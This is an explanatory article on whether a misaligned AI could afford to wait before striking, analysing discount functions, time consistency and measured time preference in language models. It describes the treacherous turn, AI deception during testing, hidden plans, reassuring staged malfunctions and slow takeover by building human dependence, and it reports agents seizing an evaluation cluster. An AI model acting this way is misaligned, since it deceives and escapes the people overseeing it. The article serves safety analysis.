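# AI indifference to time and the risk of slow catastrophe

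## The argument that a machine could afford to wait

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal need not care when it reaches that goal. If people would try to stop the system, it could wait decades until they are no longer watching, or choose a method that takes centuries to work, and by its own standard it might lose nothing. Most writing about AI catastrophe deals with sudden events, such as a program that improves itself within days or a takeover that is finished before anyone responds. A smaller body of work deals with slow catastrophes, and its central claim is that a machine loses less by waiting than a person does. This claim applies only to a system whose far-reaching aims conflict with human interests, and it is no reason to think that such a system exists or will exist.

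### Agents, goals and training

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions based on the results it expects. A chess program is a simple example. Theorists represent an agent's goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent seldom knows which outcome will follow an action, it compares actions by *expected value*, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 100 and a 50% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 50, so the agent would trade it for a guaranteed 51.

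*Instrumental reasoning* means working back from a goal to whatever would help achieve it, such as money, information or staying switched on. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an AI whose only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture. The system searches for the plan most likely to produce a proof. Letting people use resources for other purposes makes a proof less likely, so the search favours plans in which they can't. The system may correctly predict that people would disapprove, but this doesn't affect its choice of plan because their approval isn't part of its objective. Turner adds that the system acts without ill will.

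*From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, calls a system aligned if it acts in line with what some chosen party values, and that party could be one person, an organisation or all of humanity. A system that does not is *misaligned*. The theorem-prover is misaligned with people in general even though it does exactly what its designers wrote down.

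Many current systems are trained partly by *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. The system acts in a series of *time steps*, and after a step it may receive a *reward*, which is a number. Training adjusts the system so that it more often does what led to a high total reward. An *episode* is one complete run, such as a game of chess, after which everything starts again. Where the episode ends matters for patience, because anything that happens afterwards doesn't count towards the total.

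### Three things people call urgency

People use "urgency" to mean a feeling, a preference or a fact about the situation. The feeling is the pressure someone notices before a deadline. The preference is what economists call *pure time preference*, which means valuing an outcome less only because it comes later. They write it as a yearly rate, ρ (rho). Someone with a ρ of 3 per cent treats a benefit due next year as worth about 3 per cent less than the same benefit today, even if it is certain to arrive. A *patient agent* is one whose ρ is zero or close to it. The fact is a practical reason to act soon, such as an opportunity that is about to close.

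An agent can have a practical reason to hurry without feeling impatient or having a pure time preference. Consider a program that steers a telescope and whose only goal is to get one sharp picture of a certain comet into an archive. The picture counts the same whether it arrives tonight or in a hundred years, so the program has no pure time preference, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. But the comet will leave the telescope's range in six weeks and never return, so the program will try on every clear night, and an onlooker would say it was in a hurry. If the comet came back every month forever, the same program could wait until someone had cleaned the lens.

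A machine without feelings about time might therefore still rush, and so might one with a ρ of exactly zero. Predicting whether a machine would wait also requires knowing its circumstances.

### Why people hurry

Human impatience has several causes, and only some of them apply to software. People die, so a plan that takes two hundred years to work benefits somebody else. They also evolved where food was scarce and life was dangerous, and where someone who put off a meal often lost it. Hunger, fear and boredom make people want relief now, whatever they have decided about the long run.

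A program has no bodily needs that grow while it sits idle. Its operators can pause it for ten years and restart it in the same state. They can also copy it, so the failure of one computer need not end it. It still has some practical reason to hurry, because somebody may shut it down or replace it with a newer system. A system that learned from human writing may also have picked up human habits of valuing the future, and the only way to find out is to measure.

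*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a recent paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), shows most clearly how much of human haste comes from mortality alone. It considers when people should launch superintelligence, roughly an AI that far exceeds human minds in almost every field. Bostrom takes only the standpoint of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares their position to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery that may be fatal, when the disease will be fatal without it.

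His first model is one line of arithmetic. Suppose that people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence. Suppose also that a successful launch would bring medicine that holds everyone at the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which works out at a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it lengthens expected life as long as

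(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. In the general form, *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after, and the condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, with no change in quality, the acceptable risk would drop to one in three.

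The 97 per cent figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay is still modest in most of his cases, typically under ten years. It is shorter when safety research moves very fast, because the danger is soon gone, and also when it moves very slowly, because waiting then reduces the risk so little.

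So far the people in the model have had no pure time preference, yet they are in a great hurry to launch. When Bostrom gives them a ρ of 3 per cent, the best launch date moves later, because discounting shrinks the value of the distant centuries that a success would add but barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying soon. The effect can reverse if life after the launch would be much better than life before it, since impatience then also counts against putting off the better life. The hurry in this model therefore comes from mortality, which is a practical reason, and impatience in the strict sense can work against it.

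Bostrom also describes an impersonal perspective, which takes in everyone who might ever live. By that standard, he notes, his 2003 work showed that even very long delays in technology can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction. A machine whose goal refers to some state of the world, and not to the machine's own lifespan, is closer to this impersonal planner than to the heart patient. Mortal people can also favour delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

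### From the treacherous turn to strategic patience

The idea that a hostile machine might bide its time became widely known through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, tells his story of how this could happen. Driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, the accidents become rarer, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Then a team builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. The machine behaves better as its abilities grow, so the team lets it out, and it turns on them.

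Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*: an AI cooperates while it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and begins to remake the world according to its own values. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, lists reasons why an AI's behavior would change with its strength. An agent below some level of ability does better by trading with others than by fighting them, and its operators can still switch it off or change its goals. Above that level, it can take what it wants and resist correction. Turner gives a related answer to the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving AI. A system smarter than any person will also have thought of the off switch and prepared for it. It could easily prepare by behaving well until the switch no longer works.

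This makes good conduct in tests hard to interpret. If a friendly system and a system biding its time would both pass every test, no number of passes changes the odds between the two. A real pretender might slip now and then, and long testing is useful to the extent that it does.

Bostrom warned against reading the idea too narrowly, and one of his variations bears directly on patience. An AI might calculate that if its programmers terminate it, they will build a successor with a similar goal. It could then be indifferent to its own termination. It might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure believe they have learned something and place more trust in the next system. Because a later machine would benefit, an AI with a short working life could still follow a long plan. In another variation, the AI starts out with no plan to deceive anyone. Its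 goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for years it does so by being useful. Once it is clever enough, it realizes that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it.

The length of the wait doesn't matter to Bostrom's account. The AI acts when it is strong enough, even if that takes only a week.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on the limits of AI control, wrote a 2025 paper about an AI that waits, "Strategic Patience", and puts the case to general readers in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*. He thinks the literature has concentrated on "FOOM" scenarios, short for "fast onset of overwhelming mastery", in which a system rapidly improves itself and escapes control. He grants that these remain plausible, but thinks they leave out the advantage that long-term planning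 gives to a digital entity that is functionally immortal and may experience time differently from people. The passage of decades might not matter to such an entity.

In the plan Yampolskiy describes, the AI starts by making itself useful. It gathers resources, earns trust and becomes part of telecommunications, energy grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, at little risk to itself and without arousing much suspicion. People go along with this because it is convenient and makes them richer. Over decades the AI nudges policy recommendations, the allocation of resources and the structure of global governance, and people come to depend on it for security, the economy and essential decisions. By the time it openly takes control, they have almost no capacity left to resist. Yampolskiy argues by analogy that a sufficiently advanced AI could be expected to favour restraint, since biologists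 and behavioural economists often treat the ability to defer gratification as a mark of intelligence.

The analogy is the weakest part. Clever animals wait longer for a bigger reward, but that is weak evidence about whether an artificial system would give full weight to an outcome three centuries away. His other two supports also prove less than they seem to. Functional immortality removes one practical reason to hurry, the one that leads Bostrom's patients to choose surgery, and a different experience of time affects how much pressure the machine feels. Neither determines its pure time preference, so a deathless, unhurried machine could still have a ρ of 10 per cent a year if its training happened to produce one.

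The argument is also in some tension with Yampolskiy's better-known view. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said it took him almost a decade to accept that people will not control superintelligent machines, a conclusion he reached by showing one by one that the tools they would need are impossible. But a system has little reason to wait unless people could still stop it, or it is unsure whether they could. The two views are compatible if people can control such a system for a while but not in the long run, in which case its patience would be one of the ways they lose control.

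Yampolskiy also remarks that the delay might give humanity extra decades of flourishing. An AI has to provide something useful to earn trust, and on Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, an average person alive today would die before an AI that waited 60 years turned against humanity. But if the AI's help included a cure for ageing, that person would still be alive when it turned, and could lose centuries of further life.

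### The argument in four premises

The case that an AI could afford to wait comes down to this:

1. The system does not discount the future. An outcome in three hundred years is worth as much to it as the same outcome tomorrow.
2. It loses little by waiting for other reasons.
3. Starting late, or using a slow method, raises its chance of success.
4. It can carry the plan through to the end.

Therefore the slow plan is rational for it.

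"Rational" here means only that the slow plan has the higher expected value under the system's own utility function. The first premise is about what the system values, and the second is about its circumstances. The telescope program meets the first premise but not the second, so it works every clear night.

The argument also depends on how much the system gains and loses by waiting. Suppose a system would succeed with probability 50 per cent if it acted today and 90 per cent if it acted in 40 years. If it loses nothing by waiting, it should wait. If each year of delay takes away 1 per cent of the plan's value, for whatever reason, the late attempt is worth 0.90 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.60, which still beats 0.50. At 2 per cent a year it is worth about 0.40, and the system should act now. Over four centuries, a loss of 1 per cent a year would leave less than 2 per cent of the original value. The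 longer the plan, the smaller the annual loss has to be to count as "little" in the second premise.

The third premise covers two plans that people often confuse. A *late start* means waiting a long time and then acting quickly, as when an AI works as an honest assistant for fifty years and then seizes power in a week. A *slow method* means acting now by means that take a long time to work, such as a pollutant that lowers human fertility a little with each generation. An AI that plans a late start does nothing wrong while it waits, so there may be no misdeed to detect, and it can drop the plan if circumstances change. A slow method leaves traces from the first day, and people have decades to notice the trend and reverse it, but it may never need the sudden force that a late start ends with. Yampolskiy's scenario combines the two, since the growth of dependence is a slow method and the open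 bid for dominance at the end is a late start.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook. A plan can be the best one available and still fail because the system's goals drift or people discover the plan. If the aim is extinction, the physical means may also be insufficient, a possibility that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have examined.

All four premises assume, without support from the argument, that the system has far-reaching goals and that these conflict with human interests. Having far-reaching goals is different from being patient. A system whose only goal is to win the current game of chess may not discount the future at all, but the next century is irrelevant to that goal. The conflict is also open to dispute. Majid Rafizadeh objects in a newspaper opinion piece, *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, that people got their taste for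 status and dominance from evolution under scarcity, and that an artificial system need not inherit it. The same observation makes machine patience plausible, but Rafizadeh uses it to support a hopeful conclusion. His objection works against stories in which the AI craves power, but it doesn't answer Turner's theorem-prover, which takes resources without craving anything.

The biophysicist Stock raises a different doubt in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, arguing that a future AI would have no need to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. That may be so, but people could stop being useful, and a system that needs human labour for now has a motive to postpone a conflict as well as to avoid one. Patience could even protect people. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned and much stronger AI that spares humanity as long as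 it is patient enough, because its strength gives it a stake in how people fare.

The likelihood of the assumed conflict is unsettled. A review in Lawfare, a law and security publication, found that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* did not prove its claim that AI would cause human extinction. The reviewer named three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed against humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The argument for patience bears on the second question but does not show how hard alignment is.

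The evidence from existing systems is recent and mixed. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, discuss the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, holds that the episode went almost the way an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not come to see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully. He also argues that present training produces models that want high scores, which is a much nearer goal than the argument for patience requires. He fears a fast catastrophe, and thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

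## How discounting and horizons set the weight of the future

Whether a system meets the first premise, that it does not discount the future, depends on the weight it gives to each date, and small differences in those weights can lead to very different plans. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, gives a simple example. One agent quickly learns how to earn a reward of 0.9 per step. A second agent explores for its first 80 steps, averaging only 0.2 per step, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 steps, the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count.

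### Discounted utility

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the standard way of settling this in 1937. In his model, *discounted utility*, an agent multiplies each future reward by a weight that depends on the delay, and then adds up the results. If *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward at the next step and *w*(*n*) the weight for a delay of *n* steps, the value of a plan is

*V* = *w*(0)*r*₀ + *w*(1)*r*₁ + *w*(2)*r*₂ + …

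The list of weights is the agent's *discount function*. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two motives for using one. It can express a preference for early rewards, and it keeps the total reward finite for an agent that might run forever. Without weights, one unit of reward per step forever and two units per step forever both add up to infinity, so the agent couldn't use the totals to choose between them.

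Most work in economics and computer science uses *geometric discounting*, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same discount factor γ, so that *w*(*n*) = γⁿ. Legg and Hutter calculate that with γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 if it is ten steps away and just over 0.004 if it is a hundred steps away. If their two agents kept earning rewards forever, the explorer would have the higher discounted total only for γ above about 0.998. An agent with no time preference would give future rewards the same weights if it had a constant chance of being stopped at each step.

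The table lists several other discount functions. In it, *n* is the number of steps from now until the reward, and *t* is the step at which the reward arrives, counted from the agent's start.

| Discount function | Weight of a reward | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γⁿ | Each step of delay costs the same fraction |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ*n*), with κ > 0 | Steep loss at first, then a slow one; a smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted |
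| Power | *t*^(−β), with β > 1 | The agent looks further ahead as it gets older |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to step *m*, then 0 | Nothing after a set date counts |
| Constant receding horizon | 1 for the *H* steps beginning now, then 0 | A window of fixed length moves forward with the agent |
| No discounting | 1 | All dates count equally |

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can give the distant future much more weight than its short-term choices suggest. With κ = 1 per year, it values next year's reward at half of today's, so over ordinary delays it is far less patient than a geometric agent that discounts by 1 per cent a year. But it gives an outcome a thousand years away a weight of about 1 in 1,000, while the geometric agent gives it about 1 in 23,000. Someone who tested both agents only on delays of a few years would wrongly conclude that the geometric agent gives more weight to outcomes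 a thousand years away.

Power discounting raises a similar problem because the agent's patience depends on its age. With β = 2, a ten-year-old agent gives an outcome a century away less than 1 per cent of the weight it gives to the present. At a thousand years old, it gives such an outcome 83 per cent. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, finds this kind of function appealing because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance, and because people aged *k* seldom seem to plan more than about *k* years ahead. It is less appealing to anyone worried about slow catastrophes, because such an agent could be impatient throughout testing and become patient later without any change to its code.

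A fixed lifetime suits a machine with a known retirement date. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that designers rarely know this date, because how long people keep a system running often depends on how good its output is.

An agent with no discounting is patient in the strict sense. Legg and Hutter do without discounting and avoid infinite totals by considering only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The telescope program whose goal is a single picture of a comet fits this condition, since it either gets the picture or doesn't. In this set-up, any preference for early results has to be part of the rewards themselves, so a design with no discount function could still favour speed if it gave a smaller reward for a late result.

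### Rates, horizons and the length of a step

The usual measure of how far ahead a geometric agent looks is its *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 this is 20 steps, and Legg and Hutter write that such an agent will not plan more than about 20 steps ahead. This is a rule of thumb, as more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the twentieth step. Hutter also uses the term for the point that divides the total weight in half, which is between 13 and 14 steps at γ = 0.95. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses it for the point beyond which only a chosen small fraction of the weight remains. If that fraction is 1 per cent, the horizon at the same γ is 90 steps.

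If each step is one year, γ is about 1 − ρ, so the effective horizon is about 1/ρ years.

| Yearly rate ρ | Effective horizon | Weight after 10 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 33 years | 74% | 5% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | 100 years | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 99% | 90% | 61% |

These weights affect which plans an agent chooses. An agent that discounts at 1 per cent a year would prefer a 1 per cent chance of success today to a guaranteed success in 500 years. At 0.1 per cent, the agent would give up the guarantee only if the chance of success today were better than 61 per cent. Over a decade the two agents would be hard to tell apart, since the first discounts an outcome's value by a tenth and the second by a hundredth.

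The first premise is stronger than the argument requires. A system with a positive ρ could still prefer a plan that takes centuries if ρ is much smaller than one divided by the plan's length in years. But no constant positive rate is low enough for plans of every length. At 0.1 per cent a year, an outcome 10,000 years away keeps less than 1/20,000 of its weight.

A discount factor also means nothing unless we know how long a step is. If γ is 0.999999 and a step lasts one second, the effective horizon is a million seconds, or less than twelve days. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so an outcome a year away would keep only 0.999999 raised to that power, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, of its weight. To discount by only 1 per cent a year, a program that takes one step a second would need a γ of about 0.9999999997. If each step lasted a year, a γ of 0.99 would give the same discount.

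The calendar time per step can also vary. If an agent discounts by the step and its operators pause it for ten years, no steps pass, so the delay does not reduce the weight it gives to later outcomes. If the same agent ran a thousand times faster, it would be less patient in calendar time, because it would apply the same discount over a thousandth of the time.

Legg and Hutter observe that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A company that wants a system to manage a ten-year construction project can't use one that ignores everything after next month. This is a reason to expect designers to build systems that look years ahead, though hardly any commercial task needs a horizon of several centuries.

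### Plans that the agent keeps

A slow plan needs an agent that will still want to follow it later. An agent has *time consistency* if it sticks to its earlier plans when it has learned nothing new. People often lack it. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days would rather have $100 immediately than $110 the next day.

Hyperbolic discounting produces this reversal. With κ = 0.2 per day, $100 due in 30 days counts as 100/7, or 14.3, and $110 due in 31 days counts as 110/7.2, or 15.3, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the $100 counts in full and the $110 counts as only 110/1.2, or 91.7, so the agent takes the smaller sum. A geometric agent never reverses, because it compares 100 with 110γ whether the choice is a month away or has arrived.

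Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when people who are free to reconsider a plan will stick to it if everything goes as they expected. He separated two reasons for giving a date a special weight. The first is the calendar date itself. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this weight stays the same as the date approaches. The second is how far away the date is, and this weight usually rises as the date approaches.

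For weights of the second kind, Strotz proved that only a constant discount rate keeps plans consistent. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 compares a delay of one year with a delay of two. In 1957, they compare no delay with a delay of one year. For the plan to stay the same, the ratio of the weights must be the same both times, so *w*(2)/*w*(1) must equal *w*(1)/*w*(0). Repeating this for later years gives the same ratio, γ, at every step, so the discount function is geometric.

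Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discount function may change with age. Write *d*(*k*, *t*) for the weight that the agent, at step *k*, gives to a reward at step *t*. Their theorem states that the agent is time-consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each *k*, there is a number α*ₖ* such that

*d*(*k*, *t*) = α*ₖ* × *d*(1, *t*) for every *t* from *k* onwards.

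In other words, the agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it may not change the ratio between any two of them. Scaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so the plans stay in the same order. But if the ratio between the weights for two dates changes, there is always some choice between a reward on one date and a reward on the other about which the agent will change its mind.

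A consistent discount function gives each calendar date a weight that the agent sets at the start and never revises. Geometric discounting, power discounting, a fixed lifetime and no discounting are all consistent, while hyperbolic discounting and a receding horizon are not. Consistency does not depend on how patient the agent is. An agent that halves the value of a reward with every second of delay is consistent, and so is one that cares about nothing after Friday.

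### The reward that is always one step away

Lattimore and Hutter show how badly an inconsistent agent can do. At each step, their agent can either collect a reward or move on to the next step, where the reward is slightly larger. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on, always below 1. The agent has a constant receding horizon of two steps, so it gives full weight to the present step and the next, and none to later steps.

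At the first step, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and moves on, intending to collect then. At the second step, it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step and moves on again. The comparison comes out the same way at every step, so the agent always plans to collect the reward one step later and never earns anything.

A geometric agent in the same position does collect. With γ = 0.9, it values a reward of 1/2 at once less than 2/3 one step later or 3/4 two steps later. The extra discount from waiting until the fourth step would outweigh the slight increase in reward, so the agent collects at the third, as it planned at the first.

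The two-step agent fails partly because it doesn't foresee its own behaviour. Strotz described two remedies. One is *precommitment*, in which a person removes the later choice or attaches a penalty to it, as with a savings plan that is hard to leave. The other is *consistent planning*, in which the person considers only plans they will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter treat consistent planning as a game between the agent and its later selves, each choosing one action. In their example the game has two stable solutions, one in which the agent collects at any odd-numbered step it reaches and one in which it collects at any even-numbered step. The first self does better under the even-numbered solution, so it moves on, and the second self collects 2/3.

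Small departures from time consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove a bound on the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, that depends on how much the weights change from step to step, so a rounding error in γ won't make a sensible agent postpone its reward forever. They also note that game-playing programs often use a receding horizon and seldom suffer from it, presumably because there are few games in which waiting always leads to a slightly better reward.

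A takeover might be closer to their example than to chess. Suppose an AI system looks only ten years ahead, and its chance of defeating human opposition rises a little every year. It might postpone the attempt every year because its chance would be better the year after. It would seem extremely patient to an observer, although it gives no weight to anything more than ten years away. It would also be harmless only until its prospects stopped improving, when it would become dangerous.

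### Testing discount functions in a simulation

In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated agent different discount functions to see how its behaviour changed. At every step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gave no reward until the sixth step, when it gave 1,000. Taking the 4 at any point sent the agent back to the start of the path. The agent knew all the rules, so differences in its behaviour could not come from differences in what it had learned. It chose its actions by *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method that samples many possible futures instead of working through them all. Each run lasted 200 steps.

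With geometric discounting and γ at 0.4 or below, the agent took the small reward every time and finished with 792. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always went for the large reward and finished with 33,000. At 0.5 its choice varied, which Lamont and colleagues attribute to the imprecision of the search. A simple calculation puts the switch in roughly the same place. If a reward six steps away has weight γ⁶, then at γ = 0.4 the 1,000 is worth about 4 and an endless series of 4s is worth about 7. At γ = 0.6 the 1,000 is worth about 47 and the series about 10. The agent kept to its plans at every value of γ, as Strotz's result predicts.

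The agent with hyperbolic discounting procrastinated at one setting. At every step it planned to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, so it never set off, and it too ended with a total of 792. With power discounting, the agent took the small reward for about the first 100 steps, then began to make occasional trips for the large one, and finally pursued only that. It never broke a plan, and its total was 15,412.

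The last two results are less secure than the first. The hyperbolic formula printed in the paper implies that the 1,000 should have outweighed the small rewards at every setting Lamont and colleagues tried, and the printed power formula implies that it should have done so from the first step. Some of the behaviour must therefore come from the search method or from the way the program applied the formulas. The results illustrate procrastination and growing far-sightedness, but the argument that these functions can cause them depends on the mathematics.

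### Whether a machine would rewrite its own discounting

People can't choose their discount functions, though Strotz thought that parents and social pressure train many of them to behave as if they had a consistent one. A sufficiently capable program might be able to edit its own code. Whether it would make itself patient depends on what it would gain, which it can judge only by its current discount function.

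*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Almost all systems will then protect those functions from modification, because an agent is less likely to achieve its present goal if its later self pursues a different one.

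This reasoning applies to an agent with an inconsistent discount function. The agent with κ = 0.2 per day wants the $110 in 31 days, but it can predict that in 30 days it will take the $100 instead. Judged by its present weights, a small edit that prevents this change of mind is an improvement. The agent would also give up less by making the edit than people do by precommitting. Strotz suggested that people don't bind themselves more often because the future is uncertain and they want to keep their options open. A machine that fixed the weights it gives to future dates would keep all its options and could still respond to anything it learned.

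But the machine would still value some dates more than others after the edit. By the theorem, a consistent agent has one list of weights for calendar dates, and this agent would choose the list it holds on the day of the edit. For the two-step agent, that list gives full weight to that day and the next and none to any later date. It would collect 2/3 at the second step and then be indifferent to everything that followed.

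The hyperbolic agent would change in a stranger way, becoming more patient over time. On the day it fixes its weights, delaying a reward until tomorrow reduces its value by a sixth. But the fixed curve flattens with distance, and the agent moves along it. A year later, a further day of delay reduces a reward's value by about 0.3 per cent. A century later, a further *year* reduces it by only about 1 per cent. An agent that began with an extreme preference for the present would end up more patient than most people, and it would have no reason to regret this, since it would be doing exactly what it wanted on the day of the edit. But it might have few resources left by then, because on the day of the edit it would also have been willing to trade almost anything a century away for a small gain that week.

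An agent with a consistent discount function has no such reason to edit it, however steep the function is. Suppose a geometric agent discounts by 10 per cent a year and faces the choice described earlier, between a 50 per cent chance of success today and a 90 per cent chance in 40 years. If it made itself patient, it would wait. By its present weights, the later attempt is worth 0.90 × 0.90⁴⁰, or about 0.013, against 0.50 for acting now. Becoming patient would therefore lose nearly all the value it now expects, so it would keep its discount rate and resist anyone who tried to lower it.

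If this is right, greater intelligence would remove procrastination but not impatience, which counts against Yampolskiy's suggestion that a sufficiently advanced AI would learn restraint. The conclusion depends on the agent having a definite discount function and judging every change by it. Omohundro himself allows for exceptional systems that will want to modify their utility functions. The people who train a system can also change its discounting regardless of the system's preferences.

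### Whether reason requires neutrality about time

Some philosophers would object that a truly intelligent machine could not discount the future because discounting is a mistake. According to their view, called *temporal neutrality*, the date of a good or bad event is no reason in itself to care about it more or less. Henry Sidgwick defended this view in the nineteenth century as a principle of rational concern for one's own life. Someone who gives up a larger pleasure next year for a smaller one today will live through next year too, and Sidgwick held that a pleasure doesn't count for less just because it comes later. The economist Frank Ramsey applied the idea to whole societies, giving every generation equal weight when he calculated how much a nation ought to save. He blamed discounting on a weak imagination. His contemporary Arthur Pigou compared it to looking through a defective telescope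 that makes distant pleasures look smaller than they are.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday, even though he has no false beliefs about what the agony will be like. Most people find his preference irrational because nothing about Tuesdays could justify it. A defender of neutrality about time can ask why a pain being a year further away should justify caring less about it.

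Even in the human case, there are replies to the argument against discounting. Parfit himself thought that a person's psychological links with their later self weaken over the years, so caring less about that later self might not be irrational. Strotz objected to Ramsey that equal weights become meaningless when a society has to divide a limited stock of goods among endless future generations, because an equal share for each would be nothing.

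A more general reply comes from the tradition of David Hume, in which reason finds the means to an agent's ends but does not supply the ends. On this view, an impatient agent that knows all the facts and acts consistently on its preferences makes no error. "Rational" has the same sense in the argument for patient machines.

The first premise is about what a system in fact values, so it would not follow even if Sidgwick were entirely right. A machine with a ρ of 10 per cent would then have unreasonable preferences, but it would stop discounting only if its goals responded to philosophical arguments, and the goals of a system built to maximise a discounted sum of rewards do not. For the same reason, a proof that discounting is perfectly rational would not make a patient machine start discounting.

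## Whether present AI systems discount the future

To measure time preference, economists and psychologists offer people choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as $31 today or $85 in a week. They then look for the discount function that best fits the answers, usually the hyperbolic one from the earlier table, here with *k* in place of κ:

value today = amount/(1 + *k* × days of delay).

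Someone who values $31 today and $85 in a week equally has a *k* of (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25, and anyone who prefers the $31 has a higher *k*. A sum loses half its value when it is delayed by 1/*k* days.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard set of 27 such questions to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They also had the Qwen models answer as a heroin user, because an earlier study had found that people dependent on heroin discount more steeply than others. The last two columns of the table are calculated from *k*.

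| Respondent | *k* | Days until a sum loses half its value | Value left after a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 40 | 0.1% |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-8B as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 400 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | 625 | 1.7% |

By these figures, the models are five to eight times as patient as people when given no role to play, but none of them comes close to meeting the first premise. With a *k* of 0.0016, a sum loses 37 per cent of its value in the first year, and after a century it has lost as much as it would at a constant discount rate of 4 per cent a year. In the earlier choice between a 50 per cent chance of success today and a 90 per cent chance later, an AI with this *k* would wait up to 500 days for the better chance, but not 40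 years.

The century column extrapolates far beyond the questionnaire, whose longest delay is about six months. Each question shows only whether *k* lies above or below a threshold, which probably explains why three different models came out at exactly 0.0016. A preference for early money can also reflect the interest it could earn, as well as pure time preference. Someone with a ρ of zero who can earn 5 per cent interest will still take $100 today over $104 in a year. Ordinary interest explains little here, though, because a respondent with a *k* of 0.0016 would need about $158 in a year to give up $100 today.

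### Answers that change with the question

A more serious difficulty appeared when Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured the same thing another way, using only the two Qwen models. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model changed its answer. If a model has a stable *k*, these switching points should agree with the questionnaire results.

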